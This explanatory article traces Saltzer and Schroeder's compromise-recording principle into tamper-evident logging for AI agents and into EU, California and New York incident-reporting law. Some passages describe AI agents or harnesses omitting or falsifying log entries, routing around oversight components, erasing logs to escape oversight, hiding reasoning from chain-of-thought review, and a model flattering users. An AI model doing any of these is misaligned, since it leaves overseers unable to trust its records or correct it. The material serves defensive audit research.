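# Saltzer and Schroeder's compromise recording principle and AI incident logging

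## What Saltzer and Schroeder said about recording a compromise

Compromise recording is the computer security principle that a dependable record of a break-in can sometimes take the place of a mechanism that would have prevented it. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder took the idea from physical security in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), but doubted that it would work in computers. The same idea, usually without its name, now underlies much of the oversight of AI agents, which are AI models that act through tools, for example by sending email or changing files. The companies that build and use these agents keep logs (time-ordered records of events that a system writes as it runs), and some laws require logs and incident reports.

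A compromise here means the unauthorized reading, change or use of something a system should protect. For AI agents, the word also has to cover a harmful action that nobody authorized the agent to take.

### The 1975 paragraph

Saltzer and Schroeder, then at MIT, wrote a tutorial on shared computers used by people with different authority. Penetration exercises on a large number of general-purpose systems had all shown that users could write programs to get at information they had no right to. Nobody had a method for building a large system without flaws, so Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight design principles. They advised designers to keep protection mechanisms small, deny access by default, check every access, avoid relying on a secret design, require two keys where feasible, give each program and user the least privilege the job needs, share little mechanism between users, and make protection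 easy to use.

They then added two principles from analysts of physical security which, they wrote, "apply only imperfectly to computer systems". One is the work factor, which compares the effort needed to defeat a mechanism with the attacker's resources. Typing all 456,976 possible four-letter passwords at a terminal would take a person a long time, but a machine that tries a million a second would finish in less than half a second. However, attackers often get in by waiting for a hardware fault or searching for a programming error, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that takes.

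Saltzer and Schroeder discuss compromise recording in one eight-sentence paragraph. They present it as a view held by other people, opening with "It is sometimes suggested". The suggestion is that designers can use mechanisms that reliably record a compromise "in place of more elaborate mechanisms that completely prevent loss". Most of the difficulty is in making the recording reliable.

Saltzer and Schroeder give three examples. If the owners of a tactical plan know that it has leaked, they may be able to draw up a different one, which makes the leaked version worthless. An unbreakable padlock on a flimsy file cabinet will not keep a thief from the papers, but the thief has to damage the cabinet to reach them, and the next legitimate user will notice. Many computer systems of the time recorded when someone had last used each file, and this record might help expose unauthorized use if it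 was tamperproof and the file's owner saw it.

Saltzer and Schroeder observed, however, that designers rarely used this approach in computers because it is hard to guarantee discovery "once security is broken". A break-in usually causes no physical damage. A clever attacker can undo logical damage (changes to programs and data) and any records of tampering that the machine stores internally.

Later lists of security principles often reproduce the opening sentence and leave out the objection. *Complying with Cybersecurity Legislation* (2026), a paper on the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity rules, describes compromise recording with only that sentence in its table of secure design principles. Saltzer and Schroeder did not recommend replacing prevention with records, but anyone who reads about the principle in such a table will probably conclude that they did. In their summary, they told designers to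 rely on the eight principles and added only that compromise recording "may be a useful strategy".

### Four conditions

Recording helps in these examples only because several conditions hold at once, and there seem to be four. The list is an interpretation of the examples, as Saltzer and Schroeder did not state any such conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | Where the 1975 examples show it |
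|---|---|---|
| Capture | The compromise leaves a record | Nobody can get into the locked cabinet without damaging it |
| Survival | The record outlasts tampering | The damage to the cabinet stays; the date of last use must be tamperproof |
| Discovery | Someone reads the record in time | The next user sees the damage; the file's owner receives the date |
| Repair | Knowing of the loss lets someone limit it | The plan's owners replace it |

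No single example covers all four conditions. The tactical plan illustrates only repair, since its owners already know of the leak. The cabinet does well on capture, survival and discovery but offers no repair, because the thief has read the papers, and if they were medical files, nobody can issue new ones. A tactical plan locked in the flimsy cabinet would meet every condition. The date of last use is the weakest example. Saltzer and Schroeder attached two provisos to it, and the record is also easy to lose without any tampering, because each use overwrites the previous date. If an intruder reads a file on Tuesday and the owner opens it on Wednesday before checking the date, the trace of the intruder is lost.

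Saltzer and Schroeder's objection is about whether the record survives. They said the compromise might go undiscovered, which is fair, because nobody can discover it from a record the attacker has erased. They raised no doubt about repair. Their remark about physical damage also applies to whether the compromise is recorded at all, since copying a file causes no physical damage and a computer keeps a trace of the copying only if someone designed it to.

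The objection applies only to records kept on the machine the attacker has broken into. A paper copy avoids the problem, as does a copy on another machine, unless the attacker breaks into that machine too.

In a footnote to the objection, Saltzer and Schroeder mentioned a different way around it, which they credited to "Hollingsworth" (a misspelling of Hollingworth). Designers would secretly build in what look like exploitable errors and monitor any attempt to exploit them. *Enhancing Computer System Security*, a 1973 RAND paper by Dennis Hollingworth, called this an "entrapment strategy" and offered it as a partial solution. The monitor raises the alarm while the intruder is trying to exploit a fake flaw and so, with luck, before the intruder controls anything that could erase the record. But the strategy catches only intruders who try the fake flaws. It also depends on their not knowing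 which flaws are fake, which is hard to reconcile with the advice against relying on a secret design. Saltzer and Schroeder found the suggestion interesting but did not pursue it, because they considered it a matter of counterintelligence.

### From doubtful principle to routine practice

Within a decade, the US Department of Defense had included record-keeping in its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, better known as the Orange Book, which appeared in 1983 and became a departmental standard in 1985. The Orange Book graded systems from division D, the lowest, up to A. Systems in class C2 and above had to keep an audit trail and protect it from modification and destruction. An audit trail is the set of logs and related records from which an outsider can reconstruct who did what and under whose authority. These systems also had to have access controls, however good their audit trails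 were.

The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems* (1987) gives practical advice and lists five goals for auditing, including reviewing access patterns and deterring habitual intruders. The fifth goal is closest to the 1975 idea: even when someone bypasses the protection, the audit trail helps to assess and so control the damage.

Much of the guide seems intended to answer the 1975 objection with the hardware of the day. The Center suggested writing the trail to a device that can write but not read back, so that an attacker cannot find and alter old entries, or forwarding it to a dedicated processor. An attacker might still switch off the recording, but a long gap in the trail would then be a warning. The guide also recommended reviewing the trail at least once a week. At class B3 and above, the system had to alert the security administrator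 immediately when suspicious events passed a threshold and, if the events continued, take the least disruptive action that would stop them.

Recording every event fills a system's storage and slows it down, a problem the 1975 examples do not show. The system runs better if it records only chosen events, but the Center warned that it is hard to predict which events will matter later.

The administrator was a harder problem, because an administrator could stop the audit, corrupt files for personal gain and then start the audit again. The Center proposed making the auditor a different person from the administrator, or letting one person turn the audit off and only another turn it back on. It conceded that no audit mechanism would ever be free of risk. It also noted that in the lower classes of system, the audit trail may be the main tool for detecting a compromise but is also easiest to corrupt.

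In their textbook *Principles of Computer System Design*, Saltzer and Kaashoek (2009) revised the 1975 list and left out both of the principles from physical security. Elsewhere in the same chapter, however, they required a tamper-proof log of every authorization decision, which the 1975 paper had treated as a doubtful prospect. The requirement was part of what they called the safety net approach, in which a designer never assumes that the design is right. If an adversary succeeds "despite all security mechanisms", the log may supply evidence for a prosecution and may show the designers which of their assumptions was wrong.

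In *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, Smith (2012) wrote that simplicity, complete mediation and psychological acceptability had dropped out of practice, while compromise recording, in the form of event logging and auditing, had become essential to every secure system. He still did not list it separately among the eight principles in his textbook, but included it in "continuous improvement", the practice of repeatedly assessing how well security measures work and correcting them.

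Smith's phrase "every secure system" is a practitioner's judgment, since he had reviewed twelve textbooks and reported no survey of systems. It is still believable. The introduction to CyBOK (2021), the Cyber Security Body of Knowledge, likewise says that most systems log security events and that security teams rely heavily on those logs to detect intrusions.

### Substitute, fallback or companion

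Smith's finding vindicates the principle that Saltzer and Schroeder doubted, but only in Smith's paraphrase, which says that a system should keep records of attacks even if it fails to block them. The 1975 sentence was about using records in place of prevention, which Smith's paraphrase does not propose.

People interpret the principle in at least three ways. In the first, recording replaces some preventive mechanism, and the designer relies on finding out about a compromise afterwards. In the second, which Saltzer and Kaashoek used, prevention stays in full and the record is a fallback for when it fails. In the third, recording routinely accompanies prevention and is useful whether or not anything goes wrong. *Towards a Periodic Table of Computer System Design Principles* (2025), a catalogue of design ideas, has a single entry for access control and auditing, under which designers define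 permissions and log every access.

These readings imply very different requirements for a record. A substitute has to meet all four conditions for every compromise that matters, because there is no other protection. A fallback has to survive the attack that defeated everything else. That is a severe test, but an owner whose fallback fails is no worse protected than one who had only prevention. A companion can be incomplete, since a log that misses one event in ten is still useful to an administrator who wants to know why a server slowed down or who changed a setting.

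Organizations that log everything have mostly kept their preventive controls, so universal logging is good evidence for reading the principle as recording alongside prevention, and weak evidence for reading it as recording instead of prevention. CyBOK keeps the substitute wording and adds that the merits and costs of recording and prevention are "highly context-dependent". That seems right, but the designer still has to do most of the work of weighing the two for a particular system.

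### The principle in writing about AI

Few authors writing about AI mention compromise recording by name. Tallam does in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), and treats the record as a basic part of an agent system rather than a fallback. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) is more typical, and its introduction credits the 1975 paper with eight principles.

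In *Saltzer & Schroeder for 2030*, Patnaik, Hallett and Rashid (2024) also counted eight principles and mentioned neither compromise recording nor the work factor, though their paper seemed the most likely to include them. They had ChatGPT write code for storing passwords, asked it to assess its code against the 1975 principles, and considered whether those principles are enough for a world of AI-written software. They concluded that the principles need reworking.

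The idea is easier to find under other names. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term "auditability" to mean that authorized parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, during a task and after it. It recommends that developers log an agent's inputs, its tool calls and their results, and traces of its reasoning, including rejected plans. It also recommends that organizations using agents protect those logs and make tampering detectable.

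An AI agent's log is usually written by its harness, the program that surrounds the model. The model only produces output, some of which consists of requests to use a tool. The harness passes the model its instructions, carries out the tool calls and returns the results. Saltzer and Schroeder had warned that the intruder in a shared system may be an otherwise legitimate user. An agent that misbehaves fits that description, since its owner gave it the access it misuses. If the agent can also reach the harness or the files where the log is stored, the 1975 objection that an attacker can undo records of tampering applies almost word for word.

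A log can be incomplete even if no one has tampered with it. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), by default nothing records each of an agent's actions except the log the agent itself writes. ("Agent" here has to include the harness.) In one of the paper's worked cases, an agent sends four emails but its log lists only three, while a separate gateway that handles the mail records all four. Without the gateway's record, an auditor would have no reason to suspect that a fourth email existed.

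## Making an AI agent's record trustworthy

An agent's log can mislead an auditor in two ways. Someone may change entries after the harness writes them, or the harness itself may leave events out or write false entries. Cryptographers have had good methods against later changes since the 1990s, but those methods do very little about a harness that writes a bad record, which seems to be the harder problem for AI agents.

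### Hash chains and changing keys

In a tamper-evident log, an auditor can detect a later change even if nobody could prevent it. Most such logs rely on a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string (32 bytes for the common SHA-256 function). Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same string. In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it.

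Suppose entry 500 records that an agent deleted a file, and an attacker changes "deleted" to "read". Entry 500 now has a different hash, but entry 501 still contains the old one, so an auditor who recomputes the hashes finds a mismatch. The attacker can replace the hash in entry 501, but that changes entry 501's own hash, which entry 502 contains, so the attacker has to rewrite every later entry too. A computer can do this very quickly, so a hash chain stops a determined attacker only if somebody else holds a later hash, or if writing valid entries requires a key that the attacker lacks.

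The last entry in a hash chain is vulnerable even to a careless attacker, because no later entry contains its hash. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tampered with a 10,000-entry agent log at ten positions. A hash chain alone detected edits and deletions at every position except the final entry. An attacker who has just done something harmful would probably tamper with that entry first.

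Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, protected old entries with a key that changes every time the machine writes to the log. The machine starts with a secret key that a trusted machine elsewhere also holds. For each entry it does three things:

1. It uses the current key to compute a message authentication code, a kind of checksum that nobody can produce without the key.
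2. It puts the key through a one-way function, which is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse, to get the key for the next entry.
3. It erases the old key.

An attacker who breaks in just before entry 1,001 finds the key for that entry and can compute every later key, but cannot work back to the key for entry 1,000. If the attacker alters an old entry, the trusted machine will detect the change, because it can derive every key from the first.

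From entry 1,001 onwards, the attacker can write anything and give it a valid code. Schneier and Kelsey accept in their patent on the method that these later entries "can not be trusted". Kelsey repeated the point in a message that Travis H. (2006) passed on in *Interesting bit of a quote*, saying that such logs work only if the machine "is honest when the logs are written". The auditor may not know where the trustworthy part ends, because nobody knows when a logging machine stops being trustworthy, as Crosby and Wallach (2009) pointed out in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*. If an agent's harness is faulty or dishonest from the start of a run, no part of that run's record is trustworthy.

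### Merkle trees and checkpoints

Checking one entry in a long hash chain is slow, because the auditor has to recompute every hash between that entry and a hash they already trust. A Merkle tree makes this much faster. The logging software hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs, and hashes each pair. It repeats the pairing and hashing until a single hash remains, called the root, which depends on every entry in the log.

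To prove that an entry is in the log, the software supplies the entry and the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree. The auditor hashes the entry, combines the result with the first neighbouring hash, hashes again, and repeats this up to the top. If the final result matches the root, the entry is in the log. A log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries has 20 levels of pairing, so the proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Doubling the log adds only one more hash. In *Right to History* (2026), Zhang measured proofs of 448 bytes for a log of 10,000 agent actions, which is the expected 14 hashes.

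A related proof shows that the current log begins with exactly the entries of an earlier version. Crosby and Wallach wanted logging machines to supply both kinds of proof whenever an auditor asked, so that nobody would have to trust the machine to report its own history accurately.

Both proofs depend on a trustworthy root. Someone with full control of the machine can alter the entries, build a new tree and present its root, and every proof will then succeed. Zhang acknowledges that his system does not defend against such an attacker. The usual remedy is to have another party hold a checkpoint, which is a copy of the root or of the latest hash in a chain. An auditor can then compare the log with the checkpoint, which the attacker cannot change without breaking into the other party's systems.

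Checkpoints also help against a forked log, in which the operator shows two auditors different histories, each consistent on its own. When Bindschaedler and colleagues forked a log at ten positions, they detected none of the forks with chains and trees alone, but all ten after publishing the roots on a blockchain.

Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing one root for every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events. An attacker who breaks in could still rewrite the record of anything the agent has done since the last root was published. At one event per second, that is up to 100 seconds of activity, and cutting it to ten seconds would raise the cost to $22.95. They think a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for a company's internal audits, and that organizations which already agree on an auditor may do better with a timestamping service. They recommend a blockchain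 for disputes between organizations that have no intermediary they both trust.

A checkpoint cannot restore a log. If the attacker deletes the only copy, the root proves that a log existed but does not reveal its contents. So somebody also has to keep a copy of the entries where the attacker cannot reach it.

### Logging inside an agent system

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, June 2026) puts these methods into a larger system for controlling agents. It refers to compromise recording by name and makes audit a "first-class primitive" (a basic part of the system). A component called the reasoning plane decides on each action that an agent proposes. It can allow or refuse the action, reduce the agent's permissions, rewrite the details of a tool call or refer the matter to a person. Four other components, which control the network,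 identities, data and the agent's machine, carry out the decision.

Each decision produces one evidence record, which contains:

- the chain of people and agents who delegated the authority to act;
- the decision and the policy clauses behind it;
- a signed report from each of the four components on whether it did its part;
- identifiers that link the record to related ones.

The reasoning plane signs each record. The system links the records in a hash chain and periodically issues a signed statement of the latest hash. Nobody edits a finished record, and corrections go into a new one.

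Because the reasoning plane always gives the same decision for the same inputs, an auditor can rerun a recorded decision. If an attacker had taken over the reasoning plane and allowed a forbidden action, the rerun should give a different decision. Tallam notes that this works only if something outside the reasoning plane protects the records, because otherwise the check would rely on the component it is checking.

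Tallam tested the chain by deleting one random record in each of 2,000 trials. The bare chain revealed 88.2% of the deletions, missing only those of the last record. Adding the periodic statement of the latest hash raised the detection rate to 100%. The 88.2% is not a useful estimate of how well a chain protects a real system, because it depends on the length of the log. The test logs probably held only eight or nine records each, since about 12% of the random deletions hit the last one. With 10,000 records, the bare chain would have revealed about 99.99% of random deletions, but it would have been no safer, since an attacker can choose to delete the last record every time.

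In a separate test on 1,000 simulated workflows, Tallam gave the software only some of the evidence records and had it work out what the agent might have done. The software never ruled out an action the agent had taken. All these tests used a simulated agent and simulated controls, so they support the logic of the design but don't show how it would perform in a real company. Tallam also notes that an attacker could still steal the signing key or block the periodic statements.

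Tallam describes the records as "complete by construction" because every decision produces one, but this is true only of actions that reach the reasoning plane. If an agent finds another route to the network, it leaves no evidence record, and the chain has no gap to show that one is missing.

Logs also lose entries without any attacker. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, built a system that logs every approval and execution in one shared file. The log was complete when one process wrote at a time, but it lost 9.66% of entries with two simultaneous writers, 21.93% with four and 31.32% with eight. A lock that made the processes take turns eliminated the loss but made each write take about 4.5 times as long. The software that read the log also silently skipped damaged lines, so an operator would not have known about them without running a separate check. The fault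 with simultaneous writes is easy to fix, but a company that tests its logging with a single agent would be unlikely to find it.

### Integrity is not completeness

A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since the harness wrote them. It is complete if it contains every relevant event. The methods above provide integrity, and Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as an "explicit non-goal" of their recorder.

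*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves that a log's integrity does not guarantee its completeness. In its example, a company claims that a person approved every external email with an attachment that its agent sent in March. In one version of that month, the agent sends two such emails, both with approval. In the other, it also sends a third without approval, and the harness leaves that email out of the log. The log's entries, signatures and hash chain are identical in both versions. A checkpoint held by an outside party is also identical, because it covers only the entries that the harness submitted. An auditor with no other evidence cannot tell which version is true, and so cannot confirm the company's claim.

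This explains how the mail gateway could record four emails when the agent's log, which is signed and chained and passes every check, contains only three. Even the gateway's record does not settle who sent the fourth email, because a person might have used the agent's account, and the paper classifies that email as "undecidable". One verified email sent without approval would refute the company's claim, but confirming the claim requires an independent record that would show any violation.

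Approvals raise the same difficulty. In another of the paper's scenarios, the agent's own chat interface logs that a user confirmed an email to a press address, while the server that issues permissions has no matching permission. The log entry is genuine, but it is the audited system's own account. The paper's cases are invented teaching examples, not measurements. Its proof assumes that the harness may omit actions but never invents them.

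In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a coding harness called aider a hash chain over its own log, then made it leave out a reply from the model in 14 runs and insert a sentence the model never wrote in another 14. The chain verified on all 28 runs because the harness computed the hashes after it had falsified the entries.

They also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that runs the agent. Thirteen keep no append-only log, and the other three keep one that the same software writes. A language model made these judgments from the source code and quoted the lines it relied on. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 and also found no framework that passed. No person checked this finding, so it deserves a little caution.

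Omissions already happen by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends more than one in a reply, the harness rejects the reply and asks again, but logs neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent had dropped replies, for this or one other reason, in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. Of the 365 unaltered records they compared with an outside record, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

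### Careful readers and second writers

Dai and colleagues tested whether readers can detect a false record. They made a single change to each of 115 records and asked three AI models and a group of human volunteers to identify the altered copies. The test was hard because they had first refined the changes until a strong model could not pick out the altered copy from a pair.

| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Clean originals flagged |
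|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Claude Sonnet 5 did best overall, though it missed about half of the alterations. Gemini caught more, but only by raising many more false alarms. The same models correctly identified from a record what fault the agent had been trying to fix 74% to 91% of the time. A log can therefore be very useful for debugging and still be weak evidence in a dispute. The models also overstated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of their evidence that rested on something other than the agent's own words.

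A much better safeguard is a second writer, a party or component outside the audited system's control that keeps its own record of the same events. Dai and colleagues placed theirs at the two points a harness has to use, logging all traffic between the harness and the model at one, and the processes that started and the files that changed at the other. Software then compared this ledger with the harness's record, treating anything found only in the ledger as an omission and anything found only in the harness's record as an invention or a rewrite.

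In the cleanest test, the researchers fixed all the comparison rules before running three harnesses with GPT-5.5. The software reported 64 of 66 alterations and falsely flagged none of the 84 clean records. It did report missing tool calls in 15 of those 84, but SWE-agent really had dropped them. An earlier test shows why fixing the rules first mattered. The software caught 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 clean records under the exemptions planned in advance. That number fell to one only after the researchers had read the records and added more exemptions.

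They then gave a model the rules and asked it to add falsehoods that would escape notice. None of its newly written text did, but all 35 attempts that repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record succeeded. A one-line fix stopped this in the next round of 50 attempts, though a human attacker with more time might find other gaps.

There is a good deal that a second writer cannot see:

- **Actions that avoid it.** A mail gateway has no record of a message that leaves by another route. Dai and colleagues dealt with this by giving each run only one way out to the network.
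- **Content that never passes it.** The harness does not send the last tool output of a run back to the model, so the ledger held only the exit code, a number that indicates whether the process succeeded.
- **Whether a statement is true.** When the researchers made a harness tell the model that a failed test had passed, the log of model traffic contained the same lie. The process log exposed it in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide.
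- **What people meant.** A record of an approval does not show that the approver understood the request.

The operator who runs the second writer could also rewrite its ledger. Dai and colleagues compared their ledger with the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls in the GPT-5.5 runs, and every call matched exactly. Many companies that rent a model could make the same check if their provider keeps such copies. A developer running its own model in its own harness has no outside provider, so it would need to find a second writer elsewhere.

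### How much of the 1975 objection remains

Saltzer and Schroeder worried that an attacker who breaks into a system can also undo the record. Changes to the record of events before the break-in can now be detected if another party holds a recent checkpoint and a copy of the entries exists elsewhere. For events after the break-in, cryptography on the compromised machine is not enough, and the auditor needs a second writer that the attacker does not control.

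The second writer needs protection of its own. The ledger in *Hearsay* was dependable because the harness could not write to it or reach the model by any other path, which the researchers enforced with separate database accounts and network isolation. A trustworthy record therefore still depends on preventive controls, but they protect a much smaller component. Apart from the rules for each log format, the ledger and its checks took about 230 lines of standard code, which is far more realistic to secure than a whole agent system. However, none of the 16 frameworks had such a component, so for agents that run on them without added safeguards, the objection applies about as strongly as it did in 1975.

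## What the law requires to be recorded and reported

Even a trustworthy record helps only if somebody reads it in time to act on it. A company can read its agents' logs at any time, but regulators, investigators and people harmed by an agent usually see only what the law lets them demand or requires the company to send.

Software writes a log as events happen, before anyone knows which of them will matter. An incident report comes afterwards, usually from people who work for the company whose system failed. They decide whether the event was serious enough to report, what caused it and which details to include. A good report can explain things that a log cannot, but a regulator who has only the report depends on the company's candour and on whatever evidence has survived.

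### Logs under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's logging duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring and policing, and AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. An office agent that sends email and edits files would usually fall outside both groups.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for" automatic logging throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications. They must also help the provider, which develops the system or places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it in its work, to monitor the system.

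The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as software that identifies faces in camera footage. The log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who checked the result. It need not include input that produced no match. This keeps most passers-by out of the log, but if the system misses someone it should have recognised, the error may leave no trace.

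For every other high-risk system, the company has to work out which events are relevant. As *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* points out, Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent. The article also does not require a tamper-evident log or a second writer. The Act's general cybersecurity requirements may oblige a provider to protect the log, but they do not specify how.

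Article 19, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires providers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Both duties cover only logs that the provider or deployer controls, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. Six months is short for harms that are discovered late. A job applicant who learns after eight months that hiring software treated her unfairly may find that the employer has already deleted the log, and she would have to argue that hiring called for a longer period.

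None of these articles gives her a right to read the log. Regulators have stronger powers, particularly since Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), amended the Act. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, can now order a company to explain its system and retain relevant data. Its inspectors can copy and seal records. These powers mainly cover systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. The Office can also fine a company for giving it misleading information. The Act therefore relies on penalties to keep records accurate, since inspectors cannot prevent changes made to a log before they seal it.

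The logging and retention duties do not apply yet. The 2026 regulation postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, because standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not change the wording of the logging articles. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, and new units of the same type and model share the exemption. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A private company could therefore run an older high-risk system for many years without any duty under the Act to log what the system does.

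### Reports of serious incidents

Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the authority that supervises the market in the country where it happened. If the AI Office supervises the system, the report goes there. The definition, which the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) reproduces in its marked-up copy of the amended Act, covers:

- death or serious harm to a person's health;
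- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The list of reportable incidents does not include near misses. If an agent tries to delete a hospital's records and a backup preserves them, the provider may not have to report the attempt, even though other hospitals could learn a good deal from it.

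The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident, or probably did, and no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of it. The limit is ten days if someone died, and two days if the incident disrupted infrastructure or involved a widespread infringement of people's rights under EU law. The provider can send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

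All these periods start when a company becomes aware of the incident, so they do not guarantee early discovery. If an agent causes serious damage on 1 March and nobody notices until 1 June, a report on 16 June still meets the 15-day deadline. The Act requires providers and deployers to monitor their systems so that they notice incidents sooner, but the deployer's duty is among those postponed to 2027 and 2028.

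A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it cannot reach the provider, it takes over the provider's duty to report under Article 73. An authority may therefore receive two accounts of the same incident. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a record from a second party, though both accounts may rest on the same log.

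After reporting, the provider must investigate and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. This rule is sensible for AI because a provider that quickly retrains a model or rewrites its instructions could make the failure impossible to reproduce. However, the rule does not mention logs. The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures.

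The postponement did not cover Article 73. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that publishes an annotated copy of the Act, lists the article as applying from 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, gives the same date for many Annex I products. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply until 2027 or 2028, so a provider might argue that it has no high-risk system to report on yet. The amended text does not clearly settle the point. If the 2026 date is right, providers of Annex III systems have to report incidents for 16 months before they have to keep the logs that would explain those incidents.

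The Commission was supposed to publish guidance by 2 August 2025 and released a draft that September. The *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system and a way to hold providers accountable. Both purposes depend on authorities comparing reports from many companies, which a company cannot do with only its own logs.

### General-purpose models and US state laws

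Separate rules cover general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable ones. Article 55 of the Act, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers of these models to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025 and the Commission could enforce them a year later.

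The Act sets no number of days for these reports, but a voluntary Code of Practice does. The law firm BCLP lists a deadline of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the disruption is enough to start the two-day period, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). Other incidents have deadlines of up to 15 days. Developers that sign the Code also agree to send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, and to keep the documentation for at least five years.

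Besides setting deadlines, the Code helps developers discover incidents. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories agree to monitor news reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and other companies a clear way to report problems. A developer can then learn of harm that its own logs did not record. The Commission has also made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason not to report.

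California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with very large computing power. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to subvert monitoring can count even when nobody is hurt, but only if it occurs outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that erased its log to escape oversight might qualify.

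New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Neither state requires developers to keep a log of what their agents do.

Federal law could displace both statutes. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot override a state law without an act of Congress or a successful court challenge. SB 53 also allows California to accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule.

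| Duty | Trigger | Who writes the record | Who receives it | Deadline | How long it is kept | Tamper evidence or second writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, logs | Relevant events while a high-risk system runs | The system, automatically | The provider or deployer; authorities can demand it | As events happen | At least six months | Neither |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system | The provider, or the deployer if it cannot reach the provider | National authority or AI Office | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or widespread infringement | Article 73 sets no period | Neither, but deployers also notify authorities |
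| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the Code | Serious incident with a systemic-risk model | The model's provider | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Act: without undue delay; Code: 2 to 15 days | Code: at least five years | Neither, but signatories monitor outside sources |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | The developer | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if life is in imminent danger | No period for logs | Neither |
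| New York RAISE Act | Safety incident | The developer | The state | 72 hours | No period for logs | Neither |

### What investigators need

A company can meet all these deadlines and still send a report that does not explain what went wrong. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident from an organization's practices down to an individual's mistake. It looks for causes in the system's design and training, the circumstances of its use, and the agent's errors during the task. To check for these causes, an investigator needs the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system, access to the system, and information about the agent's tools.

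In one of their examples, a customer support agent normally looks up a user's past orders before giving advice. Sometimes a limit on the number of requests blocks the lookup, and the agent gives generic advice instead. From the conversation alone, this looks like poor judgment by the model. An investigator would need a record of the failed lookup to find the real cause.

An activity log is not always enough either. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI later wrote that several training changes, which had each looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the problem. Nobody could have worked that out from even a complete log of a user's conversations.

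Public incident databases rely on voluntary reports and usually lack sensitive material such as browser histories and chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts). A chain of thought can show how hidden instructions in a web page misled an agent. If it contains no bad plan, that is weaker evidence that the agent had none, because, as Ezell and colleagues note, training that penalizes models for writing out bad plans can teach them to hide that reasoning.

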